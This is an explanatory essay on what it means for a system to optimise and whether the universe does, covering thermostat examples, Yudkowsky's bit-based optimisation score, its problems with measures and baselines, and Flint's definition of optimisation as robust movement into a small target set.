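# What it means for a system to optimise, and whether the universe does

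## What has to be specified before anything can be said to optimise

To optimise is to bring something into the best condition available, or at least a better one. Mathematicians use the word for finding the smallest or largest value of a function, engineers for improving a design, and some physicists for the behaviour of nature. Hossenfelder (2017), in *Optimization*, gives the examples of a soap bubble minimising its surface area and a light ray taking the path of least time. The word has a broader use in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are. Dovetail, a research group in that field, writes in *Optimization* that optimisation "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space", and a ball rolling downhill can qualify.

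No formal definition of optimisation is generally accepted. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* acknowledges this and adds that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it. That intuition works fairly well for a growing tree or a guided missile, but poorly for the universe as a whole, which some writers think optimises by its laws and others think cannot optimise anything. Assessing that dispute requires knowing what it means to claim that something optimises.

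### Four things called optimisation

The word covers four different things, and an engineer who designs a thermostat meets all of them.

An optimisation problem is a mathematical question, not a process that takes place over time. It has an objective function, which gives each candidate a number, and a feasible set, which contains the candidates that the constraints allow. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write the standard form as minimise f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hᵢ(x) = 0. For a heating engineer, x might be the gap between the temperatures at which the heating switches on and off, and f₀ the yearly gas bill plus a penalty for discomfort. The feasible set can be empty. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *4.8 Optimization*, describe exam scheduling at the University of British Columbia, with 30,000 students, 1,700 course sections and 52 time slots. No timetable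 could satisfy the rule that no student may have two exams at once, so the schedulers allowed up to 30 clashes per section and included clashes in the objective to be minimised.

An optimisation algorithm is a procedure that searches for an optimum. Gradient descent starts from a guess v and repeatedly replaces it with v − ηf′(v), where f′(v) is the slope of the function at v and η is the step size. Poole and Mackworth run it on f(x) = 2(x − 1.3)(x − 1.5)(x − 2)(x − 4.5) + 15, starting at 4.5 with a step size of 0.05. The slope there is 48, so the first step lands at 2.1, beyond the minimum, and later steps move slowly back towards it. A slightly larger step size could have trapped the search in a shallow dip between 1.3 and 1.5. The bottom of that dip is a local optimum, better than nearby points but worse than the global optimum.

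The finished thermostat is an optimised object, but an optimised object need not optimise anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. The cap runs no search itself, but it keeps the water in because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would.

Once the thermostat is installed in a room and connected to a boiler, there is also a physical process, in which the temperature rises to 20 degrees and returns there after somebody opens a window. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) bases its definition on this sense of the word, in which a whole system moves towards a small set of configurations despite disturbances. The question about the universe is mostly about physical processes, but people arguing over it easily switch between senses of the word. A physicist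 who finds the path of a light ray by minimising its travel time has solved an optimisation problem, but this doesn't show that the light optimised anything.

### What a thermostat needs

Thermostats appear throughout this literature because they are so simple. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), the device's whole rule is to turn on the heat if the temperature drops below a set point. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) observes that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent, since it merely reacts. This does not rule it out as an optimiser, because optimisation in the broad sense does not require an agent.

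Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and a room's thermostat is set to 20. The room's state space is the set of all configurations it could be in. For now, we can describe each configuration by its air temperature alone, which can range from 0 to 40 degrees. The target is the set of states that count as success, say those from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees.

A target sorts states into successes and failures. A preference ordering is finer because it ranks outcomes from worse to better, so that 18 degrees ranks above 16 and 19 ties with 21. The ordering must cover every pair of states and be transitive, meaning that if a ranks below b and b below c, then a ranks below c. The term "preference ordering" suggests a mind with preferences, so Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, uses "state ordering" instead. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* also warns about this implication, since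 a system may move up an ordering that nobody holds. The usual term is harmless if readers don't take it to imply a mind.

An objective function adds numbers to the ranking. The distance from 20 degrees is one such function, and the square of that distance is another. Both produce the same ordering, but a room at 16 degrees is twice as bad as a room at 18 under the first and four times as bad under the second. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) argues that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. An ordering alone can't be used to make this distinction, because it doesn't include how far apart the outcomes are.

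We also need to specify a measure and a baseline. A measure assigns sizes to sets of states, and without one "a small target" has no meaning. A baseline is the distribution of outcomes expected without optimisation. Writers often use a single probability distribution as both, as Yudkowsky (2008) does in *Measuring Optimization Power* when he takes the measure to describe the unoptimised probabilities. For the thermostat, it helps to keep the two separate.

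### How the verdict changes

If success means a room between 22.5 and 23.5 degrees, the same thermostat, in the same room on the same day, now fails every hour. If the ordering ranks states higher when less gas is burnt, a working thermostat does worse than a dead one.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can still give it the goal "set the temperature to 20°", just as they can give a rock the goal of rolling down a hill. Any system can be given a goal of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues remark that a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is useless. We therefore need some further principle for choosing which targets are worth naming.

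The system's boundary matters too. A boundary around only the thermostat on the wall leaves out the room, whose temperature moves to 20, and the boiler, which supplies the heat. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, their name for a set of prior choices that includes the boundary and the test for meaningful goals. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and it concerns agency, but the parts about goals and boundaries apply to optimisation with little change.

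The choice of measure affects how impressive success looks. If every degree from 0 to 40 counts equally, the target of one degree takes up a fortieth of the state space. If the range is restricted to 15 to 25 degrees, which may be all that occurs in a lived-in flat, the same target takes up a tenth. Both figures are valid, but Yudkowsky computes his score for optimisation, in bits, from a share of this kind, so the choice of measure largely determines the score.

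A baseline also has to be specified. In January the unheated room would cool towards 5 degrees, so finding it at 20 needs explaining. On a spring day with 20 degrees outside, the room would settle at 20 with the boiler off, so the thermostat doesn't explain the temperature. Altair describes the same problem using imaginary space probes that land on a cratered planet and roll into clusters. The clusters would surprise somebody who expected level ground, but not somebody who knew about the craters. His follow-up, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, considers counterfactual comparisons because some systems' trajectories move up the ordering by default.

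A baseline is harder to find for some kinds of system than for others. *Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019) contrasts search algorithms with controllers such as thermostats. A search algorithm has an explicit space of candidates, so one can compare its output with a random candidate. A controller takes one path through the world, and the other paths it might have taken exist only in someone's account of what could have happened. Demski thinks this makes the un-optimised baseline much less clear. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls the choice of default distribution basically the entire problem. That seems too strong for a thermostat, which has an off switch, but it may be right for a system without one.

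### Systems, states and entropy

The arguments about the universe also borrow some vocabulary from physics and from the mathematics of change.

A dynamical system is a set of states together with a rule that takes each state to the next. The sequence of states it passes through is its trajectory. For example, suppose an unheated room closes one hundredth of the gap to the outside temperature every minute. If the room starts at 15 degrees and it is 5 degrees outside, the room cools by 0.1 degrees in the first minute, to 14.9, and by a little less in each minute after that.

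A basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system ends in a given target set. Flint's example is a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the valley and goes somewhere else if released beyond the rim. The edges of a basin can be much less regular than those of a valley. *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization* (2007) reports search algorithms for which neighbouring starting points lead to different minima and the basins have a fractal-like shape. The basin of the heated room depends on the weather. In January the room ends at 20 degrees from every starting temperature from 0 to 40. In a heatwave, with 35 degrees outside, it doesn't end at 20 from any of them, because a boiler can only add heat.

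A closed system exchanges no energy, matter or information with its surroundings (physicists often call this an isolated system). An open system exchanges at least one of them. The room is open because heat leaks out through the walls and gas comes in through a pipe. Coffee in a good vacuum flask is nearly closed for about an hour.

A microstate is the exact configuration of every part of a system, and a macrostate is a coarse description that many microstates share. Altair gives the example of three coin tosses, which have eight possible sequences. Each sequence is a microstate. If one records only the number of heads, the sequences fall into four macrostates: one sequence with no heads, three with one, three with two and one with three. In the room, "20 degrees" is a macrostate, and the position and velocity of every air molecule make up a microstate.

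Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microstates compatible with a macrostate. If three coins are tossed, the macrostate "two heads" has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, because three sequences fit it, while "three heads" has an entropy of zero because only one does. Entropy also means the uncertainty of a probability distribution. The two quantities are equal when all the compatible microstates are equally likely. In that case, someone who knows only that two of the three coins came up heads lacks about 1.58 bits of information about the sequence.

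We can also measure the size of the thermostat's target by counting microstates. The same quantity of air in the same volume has vastly more microstates when it is hot than when it is cool, so if we count every microstate between 0 and 40 degrees equally, almost the whole state space lies just below 40. A boiler fault that drives the room to between 39.5 and 40 degrees then hits a target that covers one eightieth of the space if we measure by temperature, but practically all of it if we count microstates.

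### Why the universe is a hard case

It is easy to judge whether a thermostat optimises, because much of what has to be specified lies outside it. Its surroundings supply the cold it works against and the gas the heating burns. There is little doubt about its target, because someone designed it and someone set the dial. Anyone can see the alternative by switching it off and watching the room cool.

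The universe may have none of these. If "universe" means everything there is, it has no surroundings. People dispute whether it had a designer, and no one has found a dial. We can observe only one universe, so any baseline has to come from theory, perhaps from a range of universes that might have existed. Somebody must then decide which universes belong in that range and how much each one counts. *Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that talk of agency always goes with the boundaries of an incomplete description, one that leaves out some of the physical links between things. A complete description of the universe would include all of those links, so by this argument it would have no place for agency.

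Three answers to the question of whether the universe optimises are common. The first is that the laws of physics make it optimise. Hossenfelder points to the principle of least action, by which a system's observed behaviour minimises a quantity called the action, and the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* describes physical and biological systems more generally as behaving in accordance with optimisation principles. The second is that the universe was selected from among possible universes, or has a purpose. The most famous early version is Leibniz's claim that this is the best of all possible worlds, and Hossenfelder calls optimisation the scientific variant of that idea. The third is that a closed universe cannot optimise at all. Dovetail states a version of this worry for ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over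 the whole state space. Such a system could not stay in a small target region permanently, so any optimisation in it would have to be temporary.

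## Optimisation as hitting a small target

Almost any other arrangement of the roughly 10²⁹ atoms in a Toyota Corolla would be useless as a car. Yudkowsky (2008) uses this example in the post *Optimization* to explain what he means by optimisation. Faster and safer cars are possible, but arrangements at least as good as the Corolla make up a tiny share of the total, and its designers found one of them. Yudkowsky proposes to measure how strongly a process optimises by how small that share is.

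### How the score works

*Measuring Optimization Power* sets out the calculation. It needs a set of outcomes, a preference ordering and a measure, and in the simplest case the measure just counts outcomes. Let x be the outcome that happened. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as x, including x itself, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the base-two logarithm of the result:

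OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

The second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8), which is 2 bits. The best scores 3 bits, the fourth best 1 and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million result, the example in the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, scores 19.9 bits.

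Temperatures form a continuum, so we can't count them. For a heated room, we instead use a measure to find the share of temperatures at least as good as the room's. We again use the even measure from 0 to 40 degrees, and rank temperatures by how close they are to 20. Temperatures at least as good as 20.5 degrees fill a fortieth of the range, so a room at 20.5 degrees scores 5.3 bits. A room at 14 degrees scores 1.7 bits.

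The calculation doesn't depend on how the process works, so in principle it can score natural selection, an engineer and a search program on the same scale. It also matches the way people predict capable opponents. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict that the game will end in a position where Deep Blue has won. The scores of independent results also add up. If a process hits a target covering a quarter of one space (2 bits) and another covering an eighth of a second space (3 bits), it has hit 1/32 of the combined space, which is 5 bits.

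### The choice of measure

Suppose a process optimises for large squares, with sides between 0 and 1, and produces one with a side of 0.5. If all sides are equally likely, half of the possible squares are at least as large, and the result scores 1 bit. If all areas are equally likely instead, three quarters of them are at least as large as this square's 0.25, and the score falls to about 0.42 bits. The square and the ranking are the same in both calculations. Other ways of rescaling the side, again with all values equally likely, can give this square any positive score.

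The score also depends on the size of the search space. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of finding the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. The problem is probably equally hard whether one searches all programs under one gigabyte or all those under ten. But if every program counts equally, the same answer scores about 72 billion bits higher in the larger space.

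Yudkowsky accepts that somebody has to choose the measure. In the comments on his earlier post, he compares it to looking for lost keys, where a sensible person starts with the most likely places. A measure can likewise give more weight to the solutions a searcher would try first, so finding them scores few bits. He also warns that anyone who weights solutions this way brings their own intelligence into the problem. A solution obvious to an engineer would earn fewer bits on the engineer's measure than on a chimpanzee's.

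### A default distribution in place of a count

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, from May 2023, replaces the share of outcomes with a probability. The score becomes minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, under the default distribution, of an outcome at least this good. A score of two bits now means that there was a one in four chance of a result at least this good without optimisation.

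This solves the problem with the square. Suppose a machine with no steering makes squares with a side of at least 0.5 in 30% of cases. These are exactly the squares with an area of at least 0.25, so the score is 1.74 bits whether we measure side or area. The score now depends on what would have happened without steering, not on an arbitrary choice of scale.

We can score a thermostat by how unlikely the room would be to reach the target temperature without heating. If the unheated room would be within half a degree of 20 on nine spring days out of ten, finding it there scores 0.15 bits. If that would happen on one January day in a thousand, the score is about 10 bits. If it would never happen, the score is infinite.

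Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* handles defaults by taking the gain in bits between the start and end of a process, then subtracting the average gain over a set of starting conditions. On an even measure, a room that warms from 14 to 20.5 degrees gains about 3.6 bits. But if it's 20.5 degrees outside and the room would warm just as much with the boiler off, the average gain is also 3.6 bits, so the difference is zero and none of the gain is credited to the heating.

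Demski illustrates the same difficulty with Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he knows his friend is competent and expects her to reach the airport whichever way she turns. The natural default is a driver who turns at random. To build it, he has to ignore his friend's competence and keep everything else he knows, so he must already have identified the thing he wants to measure. Demski concludes that the score is better for checking optimisers one has already located than for finding them.

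Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asks whether the principle of least action would count as infinitely intelligent, because the path that bodies take always has a smaller action than the best path he could think of. If that path is the minimum, and the measure covers a continuous range of imaginable paths, the share of paths that do as well is zero and the score is infinite. But the imaginable paths aren't a default in the sense that the unheated room is. A default would require an account of how bodies would move if the principle did not hold, and how likely each path would then be. Physics provides neither, so the infinite score depends entirely on the choice of imaginary alternatives.

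### From rankings to utilities

An ordering of states is enough to score an outcome that has already happened, but often not enough to compare uncertain ones. Suppose one agent always reaches the second best of three states, while another reaches the best or the worst with equal chance. The ordering alone doesn't determine which agent does better. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises this difficulty and considers fixing it by running a reference agent, perhaps one that does nothing, and using its results as the default distribution for scoring every state in bits. These scores can be averaged, which allows the two agents to be compared.

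The averages can be misleading, though. If all three states are equally likely by default, the reliable agent scores 0.58 bits and the gambler averages 0.79. But if the states are worth 0, 3 and 4, the reliable agent gets 3 and the gambler averages 2, so the gambler scores more bits despite doing worse on average. Bits measure how rare a result is by default, and the rarest result may be only slightly better than the next.

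The obvious remedy is to use a utility function, which is an objective function for preferences. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so a sound measure of optimisation must not depend on them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a measure that counts utility above the worst outcome and uses the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good as x. For eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, the second best then scores 1.11 bits instead of 2.

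That attempt fails, partly because, as its inventors point out, adding an impossible outcome with a terrible utility changes the score. They expect the score to move towards zero, but it moves the other way. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1000 to the eight, the score of the second best rises from 1.11 to just under 2 bits, almost back to Yudkowsky's original figure. The formula also fails in the case it was supposed to handle better, the second best of three outcomes. It gives that outcome zero, however good it is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

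The same post tests a construction by John Wentworth that turns a utility function into a probability distribution. The construction does produce bits, but the difference in bits between two actions equals their difference in expected utility. Doubling all the utilities should change nothing, but it doubles the difference in bits.

### The impossibility result

A sequel in August 2023 started with the requirements for a good measure and examined whether any measure could meet them all. Such a measure compares the default distribution with the distribution that an action produces, given a utility function. The table shows how two measures fare on the six formal requirements. One is Yudkowsky's score, averaged over the action's possible results, and the other is a proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant.

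| Requirement | Yudkowsky's score | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly (continuity) | No | Yes |
| Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero | No | Yes |
| An action with higher expected utility always scores higher (strict monotonicity) | No | Yes |
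| Choosing between two actions at random scores the weighted average of their scores (convex-linearity) | Yes | No |

The seventh requirement is informal. The measure should be "interesting and not weird", which mainly means that it should offer some insight that expected utility does not.

The sequel proves that any measure that meets the first six conditions is expected utility, rescaled and shifted so that the default scores zero. One such measure divides the rise in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. An action that raises expected utility from 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 8 scores 0.25.

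In outline, the proof uses convex-linearity to show that an action's score is an average over its possible outcomes, each of which has a fixed score. Strict monotonicity means that these averages rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that the outcomes' scores can differ from the original utilities only in their zero point and unit.

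So the first six requirements conflict with the seventh. This is a weaker result than the word "impossibility" suggests, because the seventh has no exact definition, and the sequel itself treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence. (Continuity also needs an exception for the utility function that rates all outcomes equally. Multiplying any utility function by smaller and smaller numbers never changes its score, but when all the utilities reach zero the score has to be zero.)

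Garrabrant gives up convex-linearity. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the action did. An action that changes a great deal to little benefit therefore gets little credit. He measures the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, and an action raises the chance of the good one to 90%. The action scores 0.74 bits. An agent who tosses a coin to decide whether to take this action or do nothing has a 70% chance of the good outcome. Convex-linearity would give the agent half the score, 0.37 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives only 0.13. Giving up convex-linearity seems acceptable for anyone who doesn't need to score single outcomes.

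Later work has mostly avoided looking for a single perfect number. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimising power as an input rather than calculating it from results. Its optimiser takes a power k, a function to maximise and a starting distribution over states, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows without limit, probability concentrates where the function is large, and the function's expected value approaches its maximum. This definition covers many ways of optimising, but k has no natural unit, since doubling every k would leave all of these conditions satisfied.

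### Power and effort

None of these measures accounts for the time, resources or number of attempts needed to reach a result. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's first post, pointed out that if one ignores these, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every candidate in turn. With enough time, it always finds the best outcome and so gets the highest possible score.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a related objection in the same comments. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. *How to measure optimisation power* compares finding the number that must be added to x to make z, which is only subtraction, with finding true and false values that make a logical formula true,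 for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. One can set up the two tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success in both. A pocket calculator would then score as many bits for the first as an extraordinary machine would for the second.

Yudkowsky replies that people are confusing three quantities. Difficulty is how much mental effort a problem seems to need. Optimisation power is how small a target the process hits. Intelligence is how efficiently it does so, which he suggests measuring as optimisation power divided by the resources used. A commenter asks him to compare two tasks that each produce a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all ones or all zeros will do, and success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the string must be a pleasant song in MP3 format. Many more strings qualify,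 so the song scores lower, even though the first task takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky answers that the first task looks easy because we immediately see the short program that solves it. Someone who tried random strings, and learned only whether each one passed, would find a song first.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that any algorithm's advantage on one class of problems comes with a disadvantage on another. If all possible objective functions were equally likely, no search would beat random guessing on average, and a target worth b bits would take about 2ᵇ guesses. Target size would then be a good guide to difficulty. Real problems have structure that a search can use, so Legg has a point when he says that only a strong believer in this theorem could deny his objection. But the objection only shows that the score is a poor measure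 of difficulty, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as one.

The score also has a maximum that more effort cannot raise. One commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next toss. Even if the AI vaporised the coin and spent the energy of a whole star checking that the coin was gone, it would score only about 1 bit, because half of the possible outcomes already met the goal.

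Several proposals bring resources back into the measure. One participant in the 2012 discussion scores a complete system, including its hardware and available time. An exhaustive search that needs ten years then achieves nothing on a machine that will be destroyed after one. Richard Kennaway, commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (MinibearRex, 2012), suggests bits per second, but adds that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. Altair also wants to reserve "optimization power" for bits per unit time, by analogy with power in physics, and his draft calls Yudkowsky's quantity "absolute optimization".

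These repairs matter most for comparing minds and algorithms. Neither a soap bubble nor the universe makes an effort in any obvious sense, so the effort behind a result is a weak objection to saying that either of them optimises. The choice of ordering is a more serious problem.

### Where the ordering comes from

Any sequence of 30 coin tosses would score 30 bits if someone had wanted exactly that sequence. An invented goal, such as a rock's goal of rolling down a hill, can therefore produce a high score. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the first comment on Yudkowsky's September post, but added that it seems to cause little difficulty in practice.

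Yudkowsky replies that most things worth describing as optimisers keep their preferences for longer than it takes to observe them. We can therefore use some of the evidence to infer what a system prefers and how powerful it is, then check whether this predicts the rest. The gain in accuracy has to justify the added complexity of assuming a goal, a condition he also expresses in terms of message length. A preference for one particular sequence of 30 tosses fails this test because it doesn't help us predict the next 30. *What is optimization power, formally?* objects that this is just ordinary Bayesian inference applied to a vague phenomenon. That description is fair, and it means that the formula for the score can't identify a goal, but it doesn't make the test useless.

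A participant in the 2012 discussion proposes to avoid the problem by scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score. He immediately sees that everything would then turn out to have the goal of obeying the laws of physics, and to achieve it perfectly. This matters for the universe because obeying its laws is the one goal we could credit it with no matter what it did.

Biologists use a measure with the same structure and state the ordering explicitly. Functional information, which Jack Szostak and coworkers introduced, is the information needed to reach a specified degree of some function. If one in a million variants of an enzyme speeds up a reaction at least as much as a given variant, that variant has 19.9 bits. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, from 2023, extends the idea to non-living systems such as sand dunes, where the function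 could be the ability to withstand disturbance. A dune's functional information depends on which function a scientist picks.

### Luck and steering

An outcome can score bits by chance alone. A lottery ticket that wins at odds of one in 14 million scores nearly 24 bits, though its owner did nothing except buy it. A random draw from eight ranked outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average, because every outcome except the worst scores above zero.

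Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. One of his commenters replies that this repeats a common mistake about statistical significance. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a result worth 10. Chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries, yet it is evidence against an optimiser, since an optimiser would have done far better. To judge whether something steered the outcome, we need to know how likely the outcome was with and without steering, and the score measures only how likely it was without.

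Repeated runs help to show how well a system optimises. Another commenter imagines a puzzle with eight states, of which six are equally bad, one is better and one is best. A machine works on it three times and reaches the better state twice and the best state once, scoring 2, 2 and 3 bits. The total of 7 bits depends on the number of runs, so it doesn't measure how well the machine optimises, and the commenter proposes using the expected score per run instead. The machine's average over these runs is 2.33 bits. Random moves would average 0.63 bits, and the chance of them reaching one of the top two states in all three runs is 1 in 64. Three runs are too few to estimate the machine's true average precisely, but they are much better evidence than one.

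*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, instead of an outcome. For each achievable level of performance on a given utility function, it finds the most random policy that performs at that level. It then measures how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts what the agent does. If a mouse can turn left or right and finds the cheese 80% of the time, knowing how well it finds cheese improves predictions by 0.28 bits per choice over guessing at even odds. The figure is 1 bit for a mouse that always finds the cheese and zero for one that chooses at random, even if that mouse happens to find the cheese on a single trial. Someone still has to supply the utility function, and the measure ignores the direction of the effect, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 1 bit.

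In his exchange with Legg, Yudkowsky partly answers the worry about luck. He writes that whether he calls something an optimisation process depends on whether it achieves the same goal across multiple occasions, conditions and starting points. His formula does not include this condition, because it depends only on the outcome and not on where the system started or what disturbed it on the way.

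## Optimisation as robust movement towards a target

Flint makes this missing condition part of the definition in *The ground of optimization*. An optimising system tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction towards a much smaller target set, and it keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A winning lottery ticket scores well on Yudkowsky's formula but fails this test, because a slight disturbance to the draw would produce a different winner.

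One of Flint's examples is a sealed chamber that contains builders, food, materials, a power source and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents tend towards an arrangement that includes a house matching the blueprint. The basin is the set of all arrangements with healthy builders and usable materials, and the target is the far smaller set in which the house is finished. The builders will replace a wall that somebody takes down overnight, but no house appears if somebody scrambles the atoms in the chamber until no builders remain. Every basin has a limit like this, and Flint says that a system pushed beyond it "dies".

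Whether the chamber is an optimising system also depends on what would have happened from other starting points and after other disturbances, so watching the builders finish one house isn't enough to establish that it is one.

### The square root of two

Flint's first worked example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. The objective function is (x² − 2)², which has its minimum of zero at √2. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2). At each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its current estimate, and it stops when the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero.

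At Flint's starting estimate of 1.0 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004, then to 1.008 and 1.012. Suppose somebody now opens a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 3. The program carries on from there:

| Estimate | Slope | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.000 | 84.0 | 2.916 |
| 2.916 | 75.9 | 2.840 |
| 2.840 | 68.9 | 2.771 |
| 2.771 | 63.0 | 2.708 |

After 400 steps the estimate is within a thousandth of √2. The program stops after about 1,300 steps, roughly as many as it needs when it starts from 1.0. Few programs would recover from this kind of change. If somebody overwrote a central variable in a web server while it was handling a request, the server would probably crash or return the wrong page.

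Flint slightly overstates the program's resilience. He writes that, given enough time, the disturbed run gives the same answer as the undisturbed one, down to the last bit. The printed code stops too early for that. The undisturbed run ends just below √2 and the disturbed run just above it, about a billionth apart. When a reader questioned the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms are less stable than he had claimed.

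He also allows the estimate to start at any number, but the basin isn't that large. If we overwrite the estimate with 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once with the wrong answer. From −1 it goes to −√2. From 23 it jumps to −25.5, then 40.5, then −225, and never comes back. Every positive number up to about 15.8 leads to √2, apart from those so close to zero that the program stops immediately. That is still a very broad basin for a target of one number. But the program is robust only in this one variable, since changing the step size from a thousandth to 1 makes the estimates diverge even when they start at 1.0.

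### Balls, satellites and trees

The ball in a valley satisfies the definition too, because a push changes its route but not where it ends up. If the valley has several hollows, the target set contains the lowest point of each, and a push may send the ball to a different one. The ball is robust only to changes in its position and velocity. If somebody replaced it with a cube, the cube would stay on the slope.

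Flint contrasts this with a billiard table. The balls bounce and eventually stop, but if somebody moves one a few inches while they are in motion, they stop in a different arrangement. He concludes that the table has no target set to which it returns. That is true if the target is a particular arrangement of the balls, but we could also choose "all balls at rest" as the target. If a state includes velocities as well as positions, states with no movement are a vanishingly small part of the state space, and friction brings the table to one of them however often somebody nudges a ball. With that target, the table meets the definition as well as the valley does.

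His other negative example is a satellite. A nudge puts it into a slightly different orbit, and it has no tendency to return. In comments posted under the essay, a reader at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory objected that drag gradually brings satellites down. Burnt wreckage on the ground is then a target in the same way as the bottom of the valley, and only a push large enough to make the satellite escape orbit would prevent that outcome. If we add thrusters to maintain the orbit, the orbit becomes the target and drag becomes the disturbance. Flint is inconsistent about satellites, because he later uses one in orbit to illustrate a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. His first verdict was better, because an ideal orbit doesn't attract nearby trajectories as a stable limit cycle does.

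In both cases, as with the thermostat, the verdict depends on the target, and the definition doesn't determine which target to use.

The definition covers living things such as trees as well as machines. Flint imagines a sealed region 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. Almost all possible arrangements of the region's atoms are a hazy gas. A tiny share contain a living tree, and an even smaller share contain a full-grown one. Whether the region starts with a seed, a sapling or a half-grown tree, it moves towards the arrangements that contain a full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final form, but the tree still reaches full size. Some trees grow back even after someone cuts through the trunk.

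### Robustness, duality and retargetability

*The ground of optimization* compares optimising systems along three dimensions, one of which is robustness. A system is more robust if we can disturb it in more ways, or more severely, without changing where it is heading. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if somebody moves it to another street, but probably not if somebody alters a critical part of its computer's memory.

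Robustness comes in degrees. A ball rolling down a valley stops if it meets a barrier halfway. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so Flint calls the combined system more robust. But the robot also adds weaknesses. Flipping one bit in its memory might disable it, while almost no microscopic change to a bare valley would keep the ball from reaching the bottom. Flint gives no rule for weighing the added strengths against the weaknesses. One commenter doubts that such a rule could work without first identifying the part that does the optimising, because flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change that stops the optimisation completely.

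Duality is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily, but a growing tree is hard to divide this way. Natural selection is outside the sealed region and does not drive this tree's growth, though it explains how the seed came to exist. The tree's DNA is a better candidate for the optimising part, but each cell has a copy, and a copy does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the whole tree collects.

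A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target, which it then pursues equally well. In the square-root program, if we change the 2 that the slope formula subtracts to a 3, the estimate converges to √3, about 1.732. A few changes to a robot's memory can likewise make it take the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change to a valley will send the ball to a new resting place. The tree lies in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all of its cells. Flint suggests that a retargetable system comes close to what people mean by an agent, since we can steer it towards our own goals.

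Flint thinks we should stop asking whether a given thing is an "optimiser", because some optimising systems have no separate part that optimises. He compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser of that person's income, since the person could not earn money without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is one of many things it needs. Filan later commented that his answer is no, although he thinks a liver optimises for other things, such as keeping the body's condition stable. They therefore disagree about whether such questions always have an answer, and Flint says only that we should not expect them to.

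### Purpose as feedback

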